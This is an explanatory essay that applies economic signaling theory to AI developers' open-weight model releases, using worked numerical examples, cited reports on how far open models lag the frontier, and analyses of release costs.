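# Releasing model weights as a costly signal of a developer's intentions

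## What a weight release is and what outsiders try to learn from it

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to the user's input. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs become useful. The weights then hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the right software and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the developer.

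Some developers publish the weights file, which is called a weight release, and the result is an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on servers they control and let people use the model only through an app or a paid API, which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model of this kind. Developers that publish weights tend to present doing so as a matter of principle. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta gave its reason as "we want everyone to have access to the best models". A company with no interest in that goal might have published the same file for other reasons, so outsiders have to work out how much they can learn about a developer's intentions from the release itself, beyond what the developer says.

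### What a developer hands over

News reports often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the public gets. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a definition for AI that requires open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. An open-weight release can omit both. Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, makes the same distinction in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* but treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the information about training data that the definition requires.

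A weight release still gives the public a lot. A user can run the model on local machines and pay only for hardware and electricity, or rent it from any company that chooses to host it. Seven hosting platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. For most people, renting is the realistic way to use the largest models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and Meta's example of a home setup is two high-end Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

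A user can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own data. This costs very little compared with the original training run and can change the model's behaviour a great deal. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's record format, while someone else might do it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change.

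Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal workings, which an API does not allow, but they cannot see how training produced them. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of OLMo in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. That experiment needed the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different points in training, which a release of weights alone does not include.

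Besides holding back data and code, developers choose which model to release and may alter it first. Meta launched the more advanced Muse Wonder shortly before it published Muse Spark Open, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was going to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

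Publishing a model's weights is permanent. A company that runs a closed model can raise its price, block a customer, patch a fault or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies that they can duplicate indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot use it to recall the copies. However, a developer that has published every model so far can still keep its next one closed.

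### The main releases, and how far they trail the frontier

This list follows Lambert's timeline and adds Llama 4 and Meta's two releases of 2026.

- February 2023: LLaMA (Meta), for approved researchers at first, until a leak spread the weights
- July 2023: Llama 2 (Meta)
- September 2023: Mistral 7B (Mistral, France)
- December 2023: Mixtral (Mistral)
- April 2024: Llama 3 (Meta)
- May 2024: DeepSeek V2 (DeepSeek, China)
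- July 2024: Llama 3.1 (Meta), with a largest version of 405 billion parameters
- December 2024: DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek)
- January 2025: DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek), which reasons step by step before it answers
- April 2025: Llama 4 (Meta)
- April 2025: Qwen3 (Alibaba, China)
- June 2025: MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax, China)
- July 2025: Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, China)
- July 2025: GLM-4.5 (Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, China)
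- August 2025: gpt-oss (OpenAI, whose main models are closed)
- February 2026: GLM-5 (Zhipu)
- June 2026: GLM-5.2 (Zhipu)
- July 2026: Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI)
- August 2026: Muse Glimmer (Meta), a family of models small enough for a laptop
- August 2026: GLM-5.3 (Zhipu)
- October 2026: Muse Spark Open (Meta)

Two more large releases followed within seven weeks: Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 and Amazon's Ergo on December 1. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro through its API for twelve days before publishing the weights. During that time the model ranked near the top of the field, scoring 55 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

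The gap can also be measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. By that count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier (the level of the most capable models available at the time) when Meta released it. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. These figures show no steady trend. The gap also widens every day until the next release, and by December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

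These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. A likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Figures from Amazon (2026) are consistent with this. On the public coding test DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scores 75.2. On a private coding test that Amazon built from its own work, K3.1 Pro scores only 58.6, while Fable 5.2 scores 78.7 and Opus 5.5 scores 85.3. Amazon's Ergo scores 65.4 on the private test, but its lead over Kimi is somewhat suspect because Amazon wrote the test. That concern applies less to the closed models' lead over both, since that result does not favor Ergo. The lag also varies by field. Epoch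 AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber skills as of October 2026. None of these comparisons include models that laboratories have built but not released.

How far a model is behind the frontier affects what its release can show about the developer's intentions. A company that publishes a model three or six months behind gives up less than it would by publishing the best model in the world, because customers could already rent something roughly as good from a competitor.

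### What outsiders are trying to infer

A developer knows why it released a model's weights, but outsiders see only a file, a licence and a blog post, which look much the same whatever the reason. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found one that seemed designed only for a good ratio of cost to performance, one from a company working towards artificial general intelligence, and one from a company whose stated mission was to open the most advanced models to all. Lambert's list of why people support open models runs from scientific progress and fear of concentrated power to investors protecting the companies in their portfolios. Public statements do little to distinguish these motives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the signatories of a July 2026 letter supporting open weights included Nvidia, which sells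 chips; Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing; and OpenAI, which sells access to closed models.

People who ask about a developer's "intentions" may mean its values, its strategy or its future conduct, so it helps to specify which of these hidden things they mean.

A developer's values are the things it would make sacrifices for. A company that cares about wide access for its own sake will accept some loss of profit to provide it. A developer's strategy is its plan for using a release to serve its goals, whatever they are. Lambert mentions one well-known plan, in which a large company tries to lower the price of products that customers buy alongside its own. Outsiders can often guess a company's strategy from how it makes money, but this doesn't settle what the company values, since its leaders may sincerely believe in a policy that is also profitable. Future conduct covers whether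 the developer will publish its next model, keep the terms as generous, and hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about another. Meta published Llama models from 2023 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, with API access only for selected partners, and said it hoped to open-source later versions. In October it published Muse Spark Open. Someone who had used the Llama years to predict Meta's next releases would have been wrong in April and partly right in October. Neither decision shows whether Meta's values changed, because a company may change its strategy in response to the market while its values stay the same.

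For many purposes, outsiders only need to understand the developer's strategy. A developer will probably keep releasing weights for as long as releasing them is profitable, whatever its executives believe. Their values start to matter when incentives shift and the profitable choice differs from the principled one.

### Who is watching

Customers care mostly about how a developer will behave in the future. A business that builds a product on a closed model depends on one supplier's prices and rules. Publishing the weights removes that dependence for the released version, and Amazon says its customers asked for this sort of control. But it gives customers no assurance about the next version, which they will want within months. Many developers hedge by using both open and closed models, as half did in a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData.

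Recruits have more reason to ask about values. A researcher who joins a company because it publishes its work is betting several years of their career that it will keep publishing, perhaps under different management. Even one person's reasons for openness can be mixed. Lambert says he builds open models because he thinks openness helps safety and long-term innovation, because he feels that sharing the benefits widely is right, and because it was a way to stand out after starting outside the main AI circles.

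Rivals want to know the developer's strategy, above all whether a cheap or free model is a one-off or the first of several. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A closed developer can wait out one such release until its own next model restores its lead, but if it expects rivals to release one every few months, it has to rethink its prices.

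Regulators most need to know what a developer will do when its next model is dangerous, because they cannot order a recall once the weights are released. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. It also notes that users can remove the guardrails. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Several developers have published frameworks that say how they will test for such abilities. Özcan and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework works, which leaves a regulator relying on its own estimate of the company's character.

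Foreign governments face the same uncertainty, and must also ask whether a release reflects the company's aims or its home state's. This question matters because so many of the open models in use come from China. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, and seven of those eight are from China. American companies have used the rivalry with China to make their own case. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented Meta's open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot and urged Washington to support American efforts. A government in Europe or Asia can learn from the essay what Meta wants Washington to hear, but it still has to judge whether Meta would keep publishing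 weights if Washington asked it to stop.

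## When an action reveals a hidden goal: the signaling game

Employers face a similar problem when they hire. They cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be able. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an employer can infer an applicant's ability from something the applicant chose to do, such as getting a degree. Economists have since applied the idea to companies. For example, a firm may pay dividends to show investors that it is profitable (Nobel Prize organisation, *A. Michael Spence*).

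A signaling game has a sender, who knows some fact about itself, called its type, and a receiver, who would like to know it. In a weight release, the sender is an AI developer, and its type is mainly its goals. The sender acts, and the receiver sees the action, revises their belief about the type, and responds in a way that matters to the sender, for instance by becoming a customer.

Receivers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weights each type by how often it takes the action. Suppose 30 of 100 developers are of one type and all 30 release their weights, while 35 of the other 70 also do. Then 30 of the 65 releases come from the first type, so a receiver who sees a release should raise the probability that the developer is of that type from 30% to about 46%.

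In an equilibrium, no type would do better by acting differently, receivers respond as well as they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every action that some type takes. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the action reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the receiver learns nothing from the action. In a semi-separating equilibrium, at least one type sometimes acts as another does, so the action shifts the receiver's belief without settling it. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to an action that no type ever takes, so receivers may believe almost anything after seeing one. Some of the equilibria below depend on that freedom.

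### Spence's job market

In Spence's example, weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2. An education level of y costs a weak worker y and a strong worker, who finds studying easier, half as much. Education does not affect productivity. Suppose the employer believes that workers with an education level of y* or more are strong and pays them 2, and believes that the rest are weak and pays them 1.

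A weak worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, compared with 1 without it, so won't get it if y* is above 1. A strong worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, so will get it if y* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the strong workers get the education. The employer later sees how productive the new hires are, finds that the belief was right, and keeps it.

The same market can also reach equilibria in which education doesn't distinguish strong workers from weak ones. If half the workers are weak and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Everyone is then better off than in the separating equilibrium with a threshold of 1.5, where the strong end up with 1.25 and the weak with 1. In another equilibrium, everyone gets a small amount of useless education because the employer would assume that anyone without it was weak.

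Education works as a signal only if it costs less productive workers more than it costs productive ones. If it cost both groups the same, Spence shows, employers could learn nothing from it in equilibrium. So even a very expensive action can reveal nothing if it is equally expensive for everyone. For example, the size of a developer's training bill is not evidence of its goals, because a developer with quite different goals would have paid the same amount.

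Signaling also requires an available action that strong workers would take and weak workers would not. If workers could only get education in amounts of 1 or 3, signaling would fail, because weak workers would copy a choice of 1, and 3 would be too much even for strong workers. Developers deciding whether to publish weights have more options than this, because they can adjust how much they give up by choosing which model to publish and how long to wait.

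Spence separates signals, which the sender can change, from indices, such as age, which the sender cannot. Receivers can use both. In one of Spence's examples, men and women are equally productive and find education equally hard, yet employers come to demand 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women, and never see evidence against either belief. A developer's home country is close to an index. Observers might similarly demand a much costlier release from a Chinese laboratory than from an American one before they draw the same conclusion, even if the two have the same mix of goals.

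Two of Spence's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The first is that employers eventually find out how productive each worker is, which corrects their mistakes. Outsiders can seldom check a developer's goals this way, so they could misread weight releases for years. The second is that there are many senders who each enter the market rarely, and so have no reason to build a reputation for honest signaling. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they release models every few months to the same audience. Such a developer might accept a loss on one release because a reputation for honest signaling will earn it more later.

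### A developer that may or may not care about access

A signal is fully credible when an impostor would lose more by taking the action than it would gain by being believed, and the honest type still finds the action worthwhile, counting everything it gains. If only the first condition holds, nobody acts, and if only the second holds, impostors act too.

To apply this to weight releases, suppose there are two types of developer. A public-minded developer values wide access to its model for its own sake. A model seller doesn't, and earns its money by selling access. Observers initially believe that a developer is public-minded with probability 0.3. Either type gains 10 times the probability observers end up assigning to its being public-minded, through customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. So a developer that everyone takes to be public-minded gets 10, and one that everyone takes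 to be a seller gets nothing. Releasing the weights costs c, but a public-minded developer also gets 5 from seeing its model widely used. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose first that c is 12. A seller that released its weights and fooled everyone would gain 10 and lose 12, so it keeps its model closed. A public-minded developer gets 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 if it releases, and 0 if it stays closed and observers take it for a seller. Only public-minded developers release, so a release raises observers' probability that the developer is public-minded from 0.3 to 1.

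At a cost of 8, this arrangement breaks down. If observers took every release as proof, a seller could make 2 by releasing. But if all the sellers released, the probability would fall back to 0.3, and each of them would gain 3 and pay 8. So sellers release some of the time, just often enough that releasing and staying closed pay them equally. Staying closed pays 0, because only sellers ever do it. Releasing must therefore also pay 0, which requires observers to put the probability at 0.8 after a release, so that the gain of 8 cancels the cost. By Bayes' rule this happens when sellers release about 11% of the time. Among 1,000 developers, all 300 public-minded ones and about 75 of the 700 sellers publish their weights, and 300 is 80% of 375. (The 11% need not mean that each seller rolls dice. It can equally be the share of sellers that choose to release.)

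At a cost of 2, everyone releases. Observers learn nothing and their estimate stays at 0.3, which is worth 3 to each developer, so a seller comes out 1 ahead. Sellers keep releasing because observers would take a developer that stayed closed for a seller. Releasing weights has become like the useless qualification in Spence's market. Spence writes that if education pays too well relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop working as a signal.

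The same arithmetic covers every other cost.

| Cost of release (c) | Public-minded developers | Model sellers | Probability of "public-minded" after a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Release | Release | 0.3 |
| Between 3 and 10 | Release | Release some of the time | c/10 |
| 10 to 15 | Release | Stay closed | 1 |
| Above 15 | Stay closed | Stay closed | No releases to judge |

The two types of developer are clearly separated when the cost of release is between 10 and 15. This range exists only because public-minded developers get a benefit of 5 from wide access that the other type does not.

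There are other equilibria. At a cost of 12, it is also stable for nobody to release. Observers then stay at 0.3 and every developer gets 3, which is exactly what a public-minded developer would get by releasing and being fully believed. At a cost of 14, a public-minded developer gets only 1 from proving itself, so both types would prefer that nobody used releases as a test. At a cost of 8, an equilibrium with no releases is much harder to justify. Observers would have to respond to a surprise release by putting the probability that the developer is public-minded at 0.6 or less. But a seller gets 3 by staying closed and could get at most 2 by releasing, so sensible observers would notice that only a public-minded developer could gain from the surprise.

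A more practical weakness of the example is that it assumes everyone knows the cost, c. Suppose the true cost is 2 but observers think it is 12. Every developer releases, and observers wrongly conclude that all of them are public-minded. Much of the disagreement about whether a particular release was sincere is about what it cost. Costs also differ in kind. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts them by when the sender incurs them and whether it can still avoid or recover them.

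### Does an honest signal have to hurt?

A signal stays honest because of what an impostor would lose by sending it. The honest sender may lose little or nothing, or even gain. People often say instead that a signal is credible because it hurts the sender. In a well-known version from biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that ornaments such as the peacock's train are handicaps that prove a male's quality because they burden him. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) reviews how this idea became the leading explanation of honest signals and argues that it is wrong.

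The developer example shows why. If release still costs 12 but a public-minded developer gets 13 from wide access instead of 5, that developer gains 1 from releasing even when no observer hears of it. A seller would still lose 2 by copying, so the release is as conclusive as before. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved for a broad class of models that the cost honest senders bear in equilibrium has no effect on whether honesty is stable.

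Some experimental support also comes from *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), in which 196 students in Budapest played a signaling game for money. A computer made some senders "high-quality" and others "low-quality", and every sender wanted the receiver to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. In the key condition, choosing the stronger of two signals over the weaker one cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize was worth, but cost high-quality senders only an extra 200. The experiment separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the strong signal, sent it free or received 100 for sending it. The difference in extra cost between the two types affected honesty far more than what high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, and honesty was very high even when they were paid to send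 it.

This is good evidence against the handicap idea, though a bit narrower than it sounds. The high-quality senders who received 100 forints for the strong signal would have received 300 for the weak one, so the experiment didn't test a signal that honest senders would have preferred to send anyway. The support for that case comes from the mathematics.

For weight releases, this means that one common objection is weaker than it looks. A release can be informative even if the developer was glad to publish its weights. To show that it was uninformative, a critic has to show that a model seller would also have been glad to publish them.

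### Cheap talk, and signals that nobody meant to send

A developer can also say that it is public-minded. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In the example above, both types want observers to think them public-minded. If a sentence in a blog post made observers think this more likely, sellers would write it too, and it would no longer affect what observers think. Meta's stated wish to give everyone access to the best models has this problem.

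Cheap talk can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree. In the model, the sender can credibly report only a rough range for what it knows, and communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer.

In *Lecture 4*, a set of slides from an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a version with simple numbers that can be adapted to AI. Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to grant an amount of freedom equal to the model's safety, but the developer always wants 0.1 more than that. The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure, because a developer at 0.5 would say 0.6. But it can credibly say whether its model is above or below 0.3. The regulator then grants 0.65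 to the upper group and 0.15 to the lower one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so it has no reason to lie. Every other developer strictly prefers to give the true answer. If the developer wants at least 0.25 more freedom than the regulator wants to grant, even this two-way report is no longer credible, and the regulator learns nothing.

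A sender can sometimes inform receivers even when it wants the same thing from them whatever the truth is. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two products says which is better. It earns the same from either sale, so it has no reason to lie, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. Similarly, customers could believe a developer about which of its two models suits them, even if nobody believes what it says about its values. Wolitzky notes that this honesty may be fragile. If the seller had even a slight private reason to push one product, it might recommend that product even when the other was better.

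Company statements are often not pure cheap talk, because outsiders can check some of them and a false one may lead to lawsuits or embarrassment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range, with verifiable disclosure at the other end, where a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

Actions can inform people even when the actor had no audience in mind. Spence points out that a student "need not think of himself as signaling" when he invests in an education. Similarly, the public-minded developer that gets 13 from wide access might publish its weights without thinking about its reputation, and observers would still learn its type. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this idea to AI companies in general. Anything people see a company do or fail to do can be evidence of whether its work benefits society,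 and the company can't choose which of its acts people interpret this way. For example, Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights. Moonshot may not have intended the delay as a signal, but it is evidence about how much the company wanted the early revenue, or perhaps how much time it wanted for final checks.

Rosenstock is sceptical of declared principles for much the same reason that game theorists are sceptical of cheap talk. If nothing inside or outside a company enforces its ethics statement, the statement can be useless for predicting what the company will do, even if the people who wrote it were sincere. Rosenstock would rather look for signals that are hard to fake. Some gazelles, for example, leap high when they see a predator, which only a fit animal can do well. Bright colours are easier to fake, since harmless frogs can and do evolve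 the colours of poisonous ones.

A reliable signal can become less reliable once people reward it, because others learn to produce it without having the quality it stood for. Rosenstock warns that this erosion is predictable. In the developer example, a release was conclusive when it cost 12 and the stake was 10. If customers, recruits and governments come to value openness so much that the stake doubles to 20, sellers release about 29% of the time, and a release raises the probability only to 0.6. The release still costs 12, but it is weaker evidence because the audience rewards it more.

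### Why it is hard to reassure people

Political scientists have used signaling games for decades to study how governments judge each other's intentions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares coercive bargaining with reassurance. In coercive bargaining, a state wants to look resolved, meaning ready to fight over something both sides want. In reassurance, it wants to show that its goals are compatible with the other side's. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, though not impossible.

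A developer that publishes weights to win over customers, recruits or regulators is trying to reassure them. Yoder's conditions for reassurance apply reasonably well here. The audience must be unsure of the sender's goals, those goals must not be so hostile that the sender would rather act on them at once, and the audience must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. Regulators can restrict a company, and customers can leave. A developer that wants rivals to give up on a market is doing something closer to showing resolve, because it wants them to believe it will keep giving models away however much they object.

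#### Power shifts

While a rising state is still weak, it has to behave well whatever its goals are, because stronger states might act to stop its rise if it showed hostile aims. Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s, which mostly cooperated with the American-led order. American observers knew that a China with hostile aims would have done the same. A rising state's threats to fight are more credible, because it will only become more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

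AI developers also rise, and the central point applies well to them. A company well behind the frontier gives up little by publishing its weights. Suppose the cost of release grows from 2 to 12 as the company catches up. A seller and a public-minded developer would both release at 2, but only the public-minded developer would still release at 12. Observers would therefore learn almost nothing about the company's type from years of low-cost releases, and a great deal from the first high-cost one.

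A weak state cooperates largely to avoid provoking stronger ones, while a company that trails the frontier may publish weights mainly to get noticed. This difference in motive doesn't make a release more informative, because both types of developer have good reason to release while they are behind. A more important difference is that a state can rearm, but a developer cannot take back published weights, so observers are uncertain only about its next model.

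Yoder mentions a possible remedy. The established power can impose some limited containment on a rising state however it behaves, which leaves a hostile state less to gain from pretending. The same logic applies in the developer example. At a cost of 8, some sellers released because being believed was worth 10. If observers stay a little wary of every developer, so that being fully believed is worth only 6, a seller would lose 2 by releasing, so it stays closed. A public-minded developer still gets 6 + 5 − 8 = 3 from releasing. A release at a cost of 8, which was previously only suggestive, is now conclusive evidence that the developer is public-minded. Observers can therefore learn more by staying wary, although honest developers then get less credit than they deserve.

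#### Costs that fall on honest senders

A state that means to fight loses almost nothing by threatening to do so. It might stake its leader's reputation on standing firm, and that reputation won't suffer because the state doesn't plan to back down. Reassuring other states is usually riskier. A peaceful state that cuts its army to prove its good faith becomes easier for a third country to attack. Even honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals of goodwill and send weak ones instead, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

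Publishing a leading model hands it to competitors and may reduce the income that would have funded the next one, and this affects public-minded developers as much as sellers. In the example, once the cost passes 15, even public-minded developers keep their models closed. Observers are then back at their original estimate of 0.3 and cannot tell which developers would have liked to publish.

Yoder also describes a free-rider problem. A state that supports an open trading order may still keep its own tariffs high because a stronger country already maintains the order. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States was free-riding or opposed open trade. Similarly, a public-minded developer could reason that releasing its model would do little for the public if other companies already publish models nearly as good. Suppose this lowers the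 value it gets from wide access from 5 to 1. At a cost of 12, it would now stay closed, even though it cares about access as much as before. So the more good open models there are, the less an observer should conclude from a developer's decision not to publish.

Companies have the advantage of being able to sign contracts that courts will enforce, and a developer that planned to publish anyway would give up little by binding itself to do so. But ordinary public promises may be weaker. Yoder argues that voters who favour a hard line are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a conciliatory promise to a rival country. Shareholders could well react the same way to a company that promised open models and then closed a profitable one. Outside developers who had built products on the open models would object, but how much that matters depends on how badly the company needs them.

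#### Which issue drives the act

Countries can agree on some matters and clash on others, and a single action may have several explanations. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares much more about military power and shipping than about the other two, so the same claims could be alarming or fairly harmless to it, depending on China's reason for making them. A state with hostile aims will claim to have a harmless reason. When states bargain, they have less reason to mislead each other this way, because each wants concessions on whatever it values most.

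Companies pose almost the same problem, and it may be worse for them. The example had only two types, but a platform company, which earns its money elsewhere and gains when models become cheap, would also publish weights without valuing access for its own sake. A company that keeps a model closed can say the model is too dangerous to publish when the real reason is revenue, and outsiders often won't be able to tell. Outsiders do have some help that Yoder's governments often lack, because how a company makes its money is often public and hard to change quickly. This information works somewhat like one of Spence's indices, since it narrows the likely motives before the company releases anything.

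Even a release that proves a developer is public-minded may not give some observers the information they need. In the example, the developer's type concerns how much it values wide access. A regulator mostly wants to know whether the developer would hold back a dangerous model, and a company that values access very highly could be the most reluctant to do so.

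## What a release costs, and which developers pay

In the worked example, the cost of release, c, was a single number that everyone knew. Real developers face several losses at once, and two companies that publish equally good models can lose very different amounts. To estimate c, compare a developer that publishes a finished model with the same developer keeping that model closed. The training bill drops out, because the money is gone in both cases. Any extra business that the release brings in offsets the losses, so c can be small or even negative. (The value of being thought public-minded, which was 10 in the example, stays outside c.)

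### What the developer loses

The most obvious loss is sales. Customers who run the weights on their own machines, or rent the model from another host, pay the developer nothing. The developer loses only the profit on people who would otherwise have paid, so download counts are a poor guide to the loss. Customers who stay may also pay less. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models 70 to 90% cheaper to use than equally capable closed ones.

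List prices from July 2026 give a rough idea of which developers have the most to lose. Fortune (2026) compared the price of a million output tokens (words or pieces of words): $50 for Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. These models are not equally good, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August, but a company that can charge $50 probably risks far more profit by releasing its weights than one that charges 87 cents.

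Rivals can also build on the weights. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Rivals can learn how the model works from the released files, so a developer with a technical lead gives up some of that lead, while one that used well-known methods has little to reveal.

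A developer may also be blamed for what others do with its model. If someone uses a published model to attack a hospital, the developer may face lawsuits, new regulation or bad press. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository disclaims liability for any damages arising from the software or its outputs. That may protect the developer against a user who accepted the licence, but the hospital would not have accepted it. Any estimate of how much this risk adds to c is a guess. It probably adds more for a rich and famous company than for an obscure one that publishes the same file, because the famous company is a more attractive target for lawsuits and criticism.

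Finally, a developer that releases weights gives up the option to withdraw the model. When OpenAI postponed its open model in July 2025 for more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Losing this option is a cost even if the developer never wants to use it. If a developer sees a one in ten chance that it will want to withdraw the model, and withdrawal would then save it 20 of the example's units, losing the option costs it 2 units on average.

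### When the costs fall due

Quek's scheme classifies the costs of a signal by whether the sender incurs them when it signals or later, and by whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. Quek writes about threats of war, where keeping one's word means fighting. For a weight release, the nearest equivalent to the threat is the implied promise to keep publishing. The costs of a release fit the scheme roughly as follows.

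| | Same cost whatever the developer does next | Cost depends on what the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid at once** | Sunk costs: safety tests for this release, know-how given to rivals | Reducible costs: software tools and hosting partnerships that pay off if the developer publishes again |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs: sales lost month after month, blame for misuse | Tied-hands costs: embarrassment if the developer breaks a public promise to publish its next model |

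Most real signals combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop paying, for example by closing the base. Releasing weights creates installments closer to the inescapable kind, because the developer cannot stop other hosts from serving the model. But the developer can reduce the remaining installments by launching a better closed model that draws customers back.

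Most releases carry no tied-hands cost. Publishing one model doesn't make it more costly to keep the next one closed, unless the developer has also made a promise about future releases.

Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost in four experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each person saw only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, X had already spent the money and could not recover it. In the reducible version, X recovered all of it if it carried out the threat. People then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

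| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that all four kinds of cost can make a threat more credible when the cost is high, but that only reducible costs do so when it is low. This claim is too strong for installment costs. A high installment cost made threats more credible than a low one did (p = 0.040), but chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between high and no cost about 15% of the time. The evidence for the other three kinds at high cost is stronger, with p-values of 0.035 for tied hands and below 0.001 for the remaining two. Each comparison involved fewer than 300 people.

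Low sunk, installment and tied-hands costs didn't help. The average score fell slightly for each, but never by enough to rule out chance. One explanation is that a low-cost signal shows the sender was unwilling to send a costlier one. In the worked example, a low cost didn't help for a different reason. A release that cost 2 left observers at 0.3, where they began, because every type of developer could bear that cost.

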